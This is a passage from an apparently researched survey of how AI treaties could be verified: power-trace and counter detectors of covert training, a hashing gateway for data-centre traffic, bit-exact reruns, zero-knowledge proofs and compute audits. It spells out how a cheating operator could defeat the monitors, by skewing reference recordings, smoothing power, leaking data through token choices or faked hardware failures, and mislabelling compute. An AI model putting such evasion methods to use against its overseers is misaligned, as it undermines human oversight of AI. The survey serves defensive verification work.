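The true figure could be much lower or much higher, because one alarm is too few to establish a rate. That alarm also came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. There were no alarms in the 28 minutes of inference, so Kimpson can say only that the rate during inference is probably below 6.3 an hour per chip. At that upper limit, 100,000 chips would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour.

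If inspectors could investigate ten alarms a day, each of the 100,000 chips could give a false alarm only once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector is this good, researchers would need around 30,000 chip-days of declared work without a false alarm. A company could provide that by lending 1,000 chips for a month, so the test is feasible, but the detector's false alarm rate would have to be more than 27,000 times lower than Kimpson's one alarm in 8.8 hours.

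A more realistic plan is to ignore single alarms and look for many at once, since a large training run occupies many chips. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be showing one at any moment. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would push the number of alarms above 1,000. Even a run on 100 chips would be noticeable, and 100 H100s would need nearly eight months to perform the 10^24 operations at which the MIRI draft bans training.

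This works only if false alarms are independent. A software update or a sudden change in what users ask could make thousands of chips with no hidden runs stop matching their recordings at the same time. The verifier could compare the times of the alarms with the operator's logs, but a cheating operator could start a hidden run just after an update.

The same approach would be harder with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. At its false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, it would misclassify about 3,060 of 100,000 chips doing other work as training at any moment, and a hidden run on a few hundred chips could go unnoticed among them. They point out that a verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, though the classifier would then miss more training.

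### When the reference recording is wrong

A monitor that gives no alarms may not be working. Kimpson's detector learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and uses another to set the threshold. He tested what happens when either set is faulty.

If a declared workload were missing from both sets, inspectors would quickly notice and correct the mistake. When the recordings covered only the generation of answers, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

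The monitor fails without raising an alarm if idling is missing from the first set but present in the second. The detector has not learned to recognise idling, so it gives idling high scores, which raise the threshold. Training scores lower than idling, so it falls below the threshold too. In Kimpson's test, this monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and gave no alarms on declared work.

An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training a model while inspectors make their recordings. Since the threshold is set so that 5 percent of the recordings in the second set score above it, training only has to make up about 5 percent of that set to raise the threshold into the range of scores that training produces. If the first set includes training instead, the detector learns to treat training as normal.

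Inspectors can look for a silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the one with the idling mistake flagged 0.17 percent, so a single test would expose that mistake. The test was much less informative when the recordings contained training. With a small amount of training in the second set, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed one disguised run completely. With some training in the first set, it missed one kind of training entirely but still flagged every recording of another kind.

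Passing such a test therefore shows only that the monitor can detect training like that in the test. Kimpson recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would. He also wants inspectors to witness the original recordings, which is the better safeguard because it addresses the cause. Similarly, warhead inspectors must establish that a template is authentic before they compare a weapon with it.

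### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect training. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated a data centre's power use. Their detector looks for a roughly one-second cycle of computing and pausing, and tracks changes in its speed.

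When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found it in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1 percent of inference recordings. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A meter that reports only the average over several minutes would not show the rhythm.

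The most effective disguise tested hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. But a developer who cheats has to escape detection for the whole run, and after a day the detector had caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. In a test with a very small model, disguised training also took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to large models, a developer would have to perform 1.93 × 10^24 operations to get the benefit of 10^24, which would take almost twice as long or almost twice as many chips.

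Kimpson and colleagues set the detector to give a false alarm at 0.1 percent of honest sites over a whole observation period. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, it gave three false alarms. With meters at 1,000 sites, a verifier would expect one or two, which inspectors could easily handle. This low rate is the strongest argument for metering buildings, but it depends on how closely the simulation resembles real inference. The researchers had to design the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not compared it with measurements.

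Harmless activity can have a rhythm similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, servers that only process prompts, and a chip's own power management. A treaty that allowed small training runs would cause more false alarms, because the detector cannot measure a run's size.

Operators also have good reasons to remove the rhythm that training creates in power demand. Sudden swings of many megawatts can damage electrical equipment and destabilise the grid, and *EasyRider* reports that some new data centres have been refused for this reason. Its proposed power supply would make a rack's demand change gradually. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software that completely removed the pulses caused by training.

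If the smoothing equipment is separate from the chips, a verifier can put the meter between the two. That does not help if software evens out the power use of the chips themselves. In that case, an agreement might have to restrict smoothing during inspections or require sensors on individual chips.

### What the experiments leave open

None of the three experiments with real chips came close to the size of a large training run:

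| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs working together | Up to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of models trained | Up to 70 billion weights | 4 to 21 billion | 168 million |
| Disguises | 20 families, over five rounds | Four | Five, none adapted to the detector |
| Access needed | Counters the operator cannot falsify | A probe at the chip | A probe, and supervised recordings |

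Larger runs may be easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several GPUs, partly because communication between the chips leaves its own traces. Kimpson's high detection rates are weaker evidence about a determined opponent, because his disguises were not adjusted in response to the detector and did not include the one that worked best in the other two experiments. A state that could test its disguise on a copy of the detector could probably produce a better one than any of his.

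Rahman and Tajdari's method uses built-in counters, so nobody has to install anything. Using it to check a state, however, would require protected counters, which only new hardware could provide. A cloud company could use the method sooner to check its customers, because they usually do not control the software that reads the counters. Seferis and Fist's proposal for finding training runs divided among several providers depends on a check like this.

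An outside probe doesn't rely on counters that could be falsified, but somebody has to install it and prevent tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Probes and counters could also complement each other. When Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer at the wall socket, the components outside the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts during some disguised runs, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work. The GPU's own counters did not show the difference.

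Even a perfect detector of training would miss chips that are generating attempts for reinforcement learning. It would correctly classify that work as inference, even if the output were sent to another site for forbidden training. Power measurements also give only a loose limit on hidden computing, though Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that re-running the declared work could tighten that limit under favourable conditions.

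A verifier also can't tell from a power trace what a model is for. Scher and Thiergart expect the trace of a model answering questions about sport to look much like its trace on other subjects. This protects an honest operator's secrets, which Rahman and Tajdari count as an advantage. But if the agreement restricts what a model learns or how people use it, the verifier has to check the data and the computation directly.

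## Recording a data centre's traffic and re-running its computations

A data centre that sells an AI model's answers has to send them out, usually over a limited number of optical fibres. With a tamper-proof record of that traffic, a verifier could later pick any part of it and ask the prover which model produced the text, from which prompt and with which settings. The verifier could then check the prover's claims by rerunning the computation. Unlike a power trace, the record includes the content of the work, which is also what the prover most wants to keep secret.

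The most detailed plan for a recorder of this kind is the "Secure Gateway Device" in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI and four colleagues. Nobody has built the device. Cankaya also wrote several of the related studies, so they are not independent of one another.

### What the gateway records

The gateway sits on every link between the chips and the outside world. It comes directly behind the front-end server that decrypts incoming prompts, so it handles plain text. It works in six steps:

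1. A network tap captures every packet (a small unit of data) that enters or leaves.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and sends the packets on at fixed intervals.
3. A processor calculates one hash for each group of packets and sends it to the verifier, who receives nothing else.
4. The prover stores the data behind each hash, along with the prompts and settings that produced it.
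5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to deliver the matching data to a sealed facility.
6. Computers there check that the data has the right hash, rerun the computation and compare the results.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet holds one token of an answer. If one prompt produces a 120-token answer and the next produces a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover has to keep track of which prompts each hash depends on, because reproducing those 150 packets requires both prompts.

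The hashes would expose any later change to the stored data, and the prover cannot predict which hashes the verifier will pick, so the prover has to keep accurate records of everything.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of undeclared work inside the building, though it does not stop the chips from doing that work. This assumes that a secretly trained model is of little use to a state that can neither take it out nor receive its answers.

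### Glass instead of a trusted chip

No state would let a rival's device read all its traffic and send out data without restriction, and no verifier would accept hashes from a device that the prover controls. Each critical processor in the gateway therefore belongs to one side, and the other side monitors its output through an optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre into two copies of the same signal. The simplest splitter is made of fibres with their glass cores fused together. It contains no electronics, so inspectors can check it with a microscope, as Cankaya points out in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026).

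The verifier owns the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything this processor sends. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it notices if the processor sends anything else.

The verifier's processor could still leak secrets through tiny variations in the timing or brightness of its light. To prevent this, a device belonging to the prover receives the hashes and resends them on a regular schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the prover's device has not altered them.

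Packet headers need a different solution. When a data centre opens a connection to an outside computer, it typically chooses one of about 28,000 port numbers. The choice can convey almost 15 bits of information to an accomplice, so the gateway replaces the number with a random one. If one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so both sides contribute. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the result is 1100. The hashes commit each side to its number before it sees the other's, so neither can steer the result. Fixed port numbers would be simpler, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections.

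Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and some pieces of glass. This avoids the main difficulty with secure processors, which is that one side has to rely on a chip from the other's industry. It is still unclear what should happen when the two sides' devices disagree, and Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false. A record picked at random is then honest with probability 1 − p, and k records picked independently are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

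1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the prover misreports 0.1 percent of its records and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance is

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96 percent.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks give the same assurance at a site with a thousand chips as at one with a hundred thousand. If the verifier made that many checks every day, a prover who misreported 0.1 percent of its records for two days would escape detection about once in 600 attempts.

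Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If a fraud involved only 0.001 percent of the work, a day's checks would have a 3 percent chance of catching it, and a month's checks a 62 percent chance. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, however, 0.001 percent of the work corresponds to a single chip.

The formula applies only to false records, not to work that left no record. To find such work, the verifier has to compare the recorded output with what the chips could have produced. If 100,000 chips can generate 200 million tokens a second and the records show 120 million, the prover has to account for the other 40 percent of capacity.

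### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a year of inference on 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They deliberately assume a wasteful setup in which every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of formatting, and every packet gets its own hash.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output | 200 million tokens per second |
| Data leaving the site | 40 gigabytes per second |
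| Data the prover stores in a year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hard drives for that data, at €500 per 28 terabytes | €22.5 million |
| Hashes the verifier stores in a year | 200 petabytes |

Even this would be less than 1 percent of what such a data centre costs. The prover could cut the volume about fiftyfold by storing only the tokens, at 4 bytes each, and reconstructing the formatting when needed. The verifier would need only 2 petabytes of storage if each hash covered 100 packets, but larger groups require more computation per check. With a single hash for a whole month, the prover would have to rerun the month's work to reproduce it.

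Grouping also protects the prover's secrets. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a verifier can hash guesses at a packet's contents and check for a match. If a packet contained one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 and otherwise predictable text, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one machine as fast as specialised bitcoin-mining hardware could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or hashes that cover many packets.

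The recording equipment should cost less than the storage. By the paper's figures, part of one programmable chip priced at about $4,000 could hash all 40 gigabytes per second. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the upfront cost of taps on the outside links at less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's. Financial firms already use similar devices, and the German stock exchange has 60 to capture and time-stamp its network traffic. But all these estimates are for traffic between a chatbot and its users. According to the draft overview, nobody has published what else flows in and out of an AI data centre, such as files and administrators' commands.

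### Other ways out of the building

The design assumes that the gateway is the only way data can leave the data centre. An engineer who carried out a one-terabyte drive in a coat pocket would defeat it, as would a hidden radio transmitter or equipment that sends signals through the power cables. The verifier must therefore monitor who enters and leaves, what devices they touch, where the cables run and whether the servers emit suspicious radio waves or sounds. This is by far the most demanding part of the scheme, and the gateway paper leaves it to other work.

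Cankaya's system overview argues that limiting such leaks to less than a kilobit per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But the necessary equipment is not ready for mass use. Manufacturers still make the best power-line filters in small numbers and assemble and test them mostly by hand.

Slow leaks matter more when the secret is small. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, based on Meta's experience with its Llama 3 model. A prover could fake failures at this normal rate and choose the exact token at which each answer breaks off. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure could carry about 13 bits, or roughly 1,250 bits a day. That is far too slow to leak a model, but a two-kilobyte program for breaking into a computer system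 would get out in 13 days. The gateway therefore protects much better against secretly training a model than against secretly using one to find a few valuable answers.

### Who is building it

Several of the gateway's parts exist. Researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and hashing and optical splitting are routine. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration gateway, with one server on each side, in a few months. They have so far tested a simulation that handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/8,000 of the traffic in their example.

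Amodo Design, a hardware company, is prototyping parts of the wider scheme. It is investigating whether optical splitters work at the speeds common inside AI clusters. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a study on MIRI's website, Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast data can leave a single tray of servers. The study tested the same idea on AI chips and found that such limits separate training from inference.

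Amodo has also experimented with wiping a server's memory. The verifier fills all the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the server returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for an undeclared model. From tests on H200s, Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a server with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without the slow disks. A full wipe once a month would keep the chips out of service about 3 percent of the time.

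The engineering work that this approach needs is progressing unevenly. In a progress report summarised in *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, Amodo rated four parts of the work as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on 1 December that the tools were not ready for use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and better tools would allow them to reopen.

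### A sealed room for the reruns

Cankaya's system overview places the sealed facility inside the prover's data centre, because sending the sampled data to the verifier's laboratory would expose what the hashes were meant to protect. The facility would contain at least three small clusters, perhaps no more than three racks in total. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and an outside party the third. All three receive the same data and run the same check, and no result leaves the facility unless their results match.

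The result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed. Arms control researchers have developed similar systems for warheads, in which a computer analyses the radiation from a weapon and shows inspectors only a yes or a no.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which neither side can fully trust. One solution is to pair them with a much simpler computer. This computer gives the AI chip the prompt and settings, then compares the chip's output with the answer the prover claims to have obtained. The chip never receives the claimed answer, so a manipulated chip cannot fake a match.

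The facility also puts the prover's secrets at risk, because the verifier's computers process them there. The verifier could program one of these computers to produce a wrong result, which would block the release and so leak one bit of information to the outside. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

If the prover can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. One reader of the draft objected that a cheating prover could pass off its mismatches as false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. This is especially serious for rules about how people use a model, because an AI system would have to judge whether each sampled exchange was allowed. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, 3,200 checks a day would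 produce 32 false alarms. A rerun should give a definite answer to a question such as whether a certain model produced a certain text, but only if honest reruns always give the same result.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

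(100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.

100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the small numbers give 0.8. Adding them to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

AI chips often store numbers with only two or three significant digits, although they use more while adding. A single value inside a language model can be the sum of thousands of products. The chip splits such a sum into parts, adds up each part and then combines the results. How it does this depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests being processed together, and it slightly changes how the total is rounded. If two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can decide which is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

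This gives a cheat somewhere to hide. The prover could choose between nearly equal words in a way that spelled out a secret message, and blame any mismatch on rounding. Cankaya and colleagues calculate, from a 2025 study by Rinberg and others, that a careful verifier could limit such messages to about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that still allows

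200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak the gateway would leave open.

### Repeating inference bit for bit

Much of this apparent randomness disappears once the verifier knows how the original computation ran. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with unmodified versions of two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

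- the type of chip;
- the weights, in the exact format in use;
- the software versions;
- the way the operator divided the work among several chips;
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together.

Two A100s from different cloud companies gave identical results. An H100 and an H200, which use the same basic design, also matched each other in one test. Results depended on the number of other requests in a batch but not on their content. Batch size is the only item on the list that changes during normal operation, and the prover can log it as one number per step.

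The one exception was atomic addition, in which many parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on details such as temperature and memory delays, so nobody can reproduce it. Cankaya found atomic additions in software that unpacks weights stored as whole numbers. A compressed version of the model Qwen3 8B gave identical results each time with one unpacking routine but not with another. A treaty could forbid the routines that cause the problem.

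The verifier does not need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. In one of the model's attention blocks, which relate words to one another, all 71 million values matched those from a real A100. The remaining mismatches occurred with short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes uses an unpublished routine. The program does not yet cover the "mixture of experts" design used by most leading models, although several such models gave identical results when re-run on real GPUs.

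Because the verifier checks only samples, the cost is modest. Checking 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes

2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations.

An H100 at half its peak speed would need about two hours to do the arithmetic. Three large server processors could do it in a day, but it would take about 30 if imitating the GPU's rounding made the work ten times slower. Cankaya considers a tenfold slowdown the minimum, and much longer exchanges would require still more processors.

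Exact reruns can also expose work that the prover never declared. An operator could add secret requests to every batch at little extra cost. If it reported a batch of 60 when the chip had processed 64, the rounding in the original results might not match a rerun with 60. This does not always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the models read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek has designed the software for its V4 model so that results never depend on batch size. That makes reruns easier but removes this way of detecting undeclared work, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software in which batch size does affect the rounding.

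### Approximate matches and zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier without all this information can still test whether a rerun is close enough. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *DiFR*. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. If the prover has to use random numbers that the verifier knows, the verifier can predict nearly every token by running a trusted copy of the model. The verifier then measures how far the prover's tokens differ from the predictions. Rounding causes a few small differences, whereas using another model causes more and larger ones. In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to recognise, with almost no errors, a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

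This method suits a customer who suspects a cloud company of substituting a cheaper model. Between rival states, it would still allow the hidden messages described by Cankaya and colleagues. It may also fail to detect small changes to how a model runs. When Cankaya compared runs on an A100 with reruns on an H100, a wrongly reported batch size made hardly more difference than the change of chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the sealed room unnecessary. They let a prover show mathematically that a computation had a certain result without revealing the data or the weights. The obstacle is that proofs take a long time to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. The computation takes about a third of a second at half the chip's peak speed, so the proof took over 2,000 times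 as long.

Proving only a sample of the work keeps the computation manageable. One A100 can produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 100 A100s can produce about 10,800. If all the proofs from one day were valid, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the work was false. Those 100 chips would make up 0.05 percent of a 200,000-chip fleet. Cankaya's system overview estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model a hundred times larger, but this estimate is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

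| | Exact rerun | Approximate match | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the secret data | The sealed facility | The sealed facility | Only the prover |
| What the prover must log | Chip type, software, batch size and so on | Random numbers | Depends on the proof system |
| Cost of checking one exchange | About the same as the original, or at least ten times as much with imitated rounding | About the same as the original, or less | Over 2,000 times the original in 2024 |
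| Main weakness | Fails with atomic additions | Leaves room for hidden messages | Does not yet reproduce a GPU's rounding |

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so they can prove that a very similar computation took place, but not that it had exactly the result the tap recorded. Current systems for language models also require the prover to reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers. But the technology is improving quickly. Cankaya has since added a note to the draft saying that it is outdated, partly because the draft underestimated how soon such proofs would be practical.

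### Checking a training run

For agreements on AI, the combination of hashes, random samples and reruns goes back to a scheme for training. Yonadav Shavit proposed it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model. The scheme has five steps:

1. Firmware in each AI chip occasionally makes a hash of the weights in the chip's memory and stores it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights.
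3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to present the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The verifier reruns a few short stretches of that run, each from one checkpoint to the next, and tests whether the results come close to the recorded ones.

The same sampling formula applies, with p as the share of chips in a forbidden run. If a country had a million registered chips and used 5,000 of them for such a run, inspectors would have to examine about 600 to include at least one of the 5,000 with 95 percent probability. They would also need a hash that the chip recorded during the run. The MIRI draft's ban on training starts at 10^24 operations, which 5,000 H100s can perform in under five days, so the firmware would have to record a hash at least every few days.

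Later work has addressed several weaknesses of the scheme, including that a dishonest owner could try to invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud make this harder by having the owner commit in advance to the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data. They also use the traces that recent data leaves in each checkpoint, since a model in training fits the examples it has just seen slightly better than others.

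Rounding is a bigger problem in training than in inference because each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences accumulate. Common training software also uses atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that a training run can be repeated exactly on a different type of GPU if the original trainer calculates with extra digits and records which way it rounded in close cases. They tested this on small models. Training software without atomic additions also exists, and according to Cankaya, leading developers already prefer it because it makes training more stable.

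Jin and colleagues accept small rounding differences instead, and rerun only a sample of a run's blocks. Each block's output has to match the next block's input, so small checks can together cover a run too large to repeat in one place. A state could probably exploit the rounding tolerance more cleverly than the dishonest cloud company they had in mind.

The firmware is still the hardest part to trust. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* proposes a separate small processor on the circuit board that hashes the weights on their way to the chip and counts the different sets. Training changes the weights at every step, so a very high count would reveal training. Manufacturers can change a circuit board later in the design process than the chip, which would save time, but the two sides would still have to trust the small processor.

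Taps could replace the firmware only if they surrounded the whole training cluster. Otherwise they would also have to capture the adjustments that chips exchange during training, which contain far more data than a chatbot's text. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of this traffic between chips. Sampling could also cover training runs spread over several data centres, though the long cables between sites would be hard to guard.

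Rerunning training also takes much more computation than rerunning inference. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights trains on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and the prover saves a checkpoint of 1.4 terabytes every ten minutes. The 13,000 checkpoints would fill about 18 petabytes, and hard drives to hold them would cost only about €325,000. But repeating one ten-minute stretch would keep 100 chips busy for almost 17 hours. For a 95 percent chance of catching a fraud that affected 1 percent of the stretches, the verifier would have to repeat 300 of them, which is more than 2 percent of the entire run.

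Cankaya therefore recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. Verifying inference would help enforce a limit on training, because a site that uses its full capacity for verified inference has none left for a secret run. The verifier could also examine the content of that inference and notice if a model was generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, which the verifier could not distinguish from ordinary use by measuring power alone. A treaty that allowed some training, as the MIRI draft does up to 10^24 operations, would still need another way to check those runs.

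## Compute audits and resident inspectors

AI companies already keep records of what their chips do, and their engineers know what each training run is for. Two proposals from 2026 would use those records and the engineers' knowledge to check compliance with a limit on AI development, including in training runs that a traffic recorder cannot yet verify. In November, the AI Futures Project, a US group best known for its forecasts, proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the figures. In August, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, proposed that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies.

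Both proposals are part of a debate about "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026).

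### A log of every job

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the November scheme in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and the person or account that started the job.
2. It converts the GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories, partly by AI and partly by hand.
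3. It publishes each category's share, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

For a research job, the log also lists the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it lists the model, the amount of text, and whether the output was later used in training. The company also keeps a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids it. A company could hide its own research by running it through a customer account whose conversations nobody may read. Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to classifying such traffic.

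Their example company spends most of its compute on "capabilities" research, which makes AI systems more able. Pacing would shift much of that compute to customers and safety:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer output that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
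| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, by about a year. They do not think a year is enough and would use the time to set up a more durable regime.

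Companies can already produce figures of this sort. Anthropic's filing for its share offering shows that most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company had published a more detailed snapshot in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). But a company that chooses which week to report can pick one that makes it look good, which is a good reason to require figures for every fortnight.

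### Reconciling the log with the chips

An auditor has two things to establish, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The compute that the auditor can see must match the published shares, and there must be no other compute. The obvious test for the latter is a subtraction:

unexplained GPU-hours = chips × hours − logged GPU-hours − idle GPU-hours

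Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks (336 hours). The log accounts for 29.6 million, and the company reports that another 2.35 million, or 7 percent of the total, were idle. That leaves about 1.65 million GPU-hours unexplained, which is 5 percent of the total and equal to 4,900 chips running continuously for the two weeks. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform 2.9 × 10^24 operations in that time, nearly three times the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans a training run.

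The auditor needs separate evidence for each number. Invoices and visits can establish how many chips a company owns, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, so the auditor would also need the cloud companies' records. It can even be unclear whose compute it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes one such case, in which a cloud company sells access to a developer's model on its own platform. Anthropic pays for the capacity behind such sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. An auditor who accepted each company's bookkeeping would therefore count the two companies' compute differently.

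A company can easily exaggerate its idle time, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that have not started work. If only 3 percent of the example company's compute were idle, a claim of 7 percent would free 4,000 chips for secret use. The auditor could check the claim against the site's power consumption or recorded network traffic, provided the company did not control the instruments that measured them.

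Research's measured share of compute also depends on the ratio used to convert between chips. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does its capabilities research on 10,000 newer chips. Research takes 17 percent of the total if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 23 percent if each counts as three. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

### What an error of 6 percent allows

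Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to evade a cap. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a system that does not yet exist. They published the proposal quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any of its details.

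The forms of evasion that worry them most are research on outside chips and capabilities research under another label. Both can happen without an outright lie, for instance if each team describes its work in the most convenient way. Dean and Larsen would have companies state explicitly that they do neither. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time:

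1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Someone would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

How much an error of 6 percent matters depends on the rule. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent. That is well above the cap but less than a third of the 66 percent in the example, so the cap would still slow the research. The same error would make the audit useless for enforcing a ban on large training runs. At the company with 100,000 H100s, it could hide 6,000 chips, which could perform 3.6 × 10^24 operations every two weeks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the related objection that knowing how a company divides its compute between training and inference reveals little about whether it obeys more specific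 rules, and is probably not enough to expose covert development.

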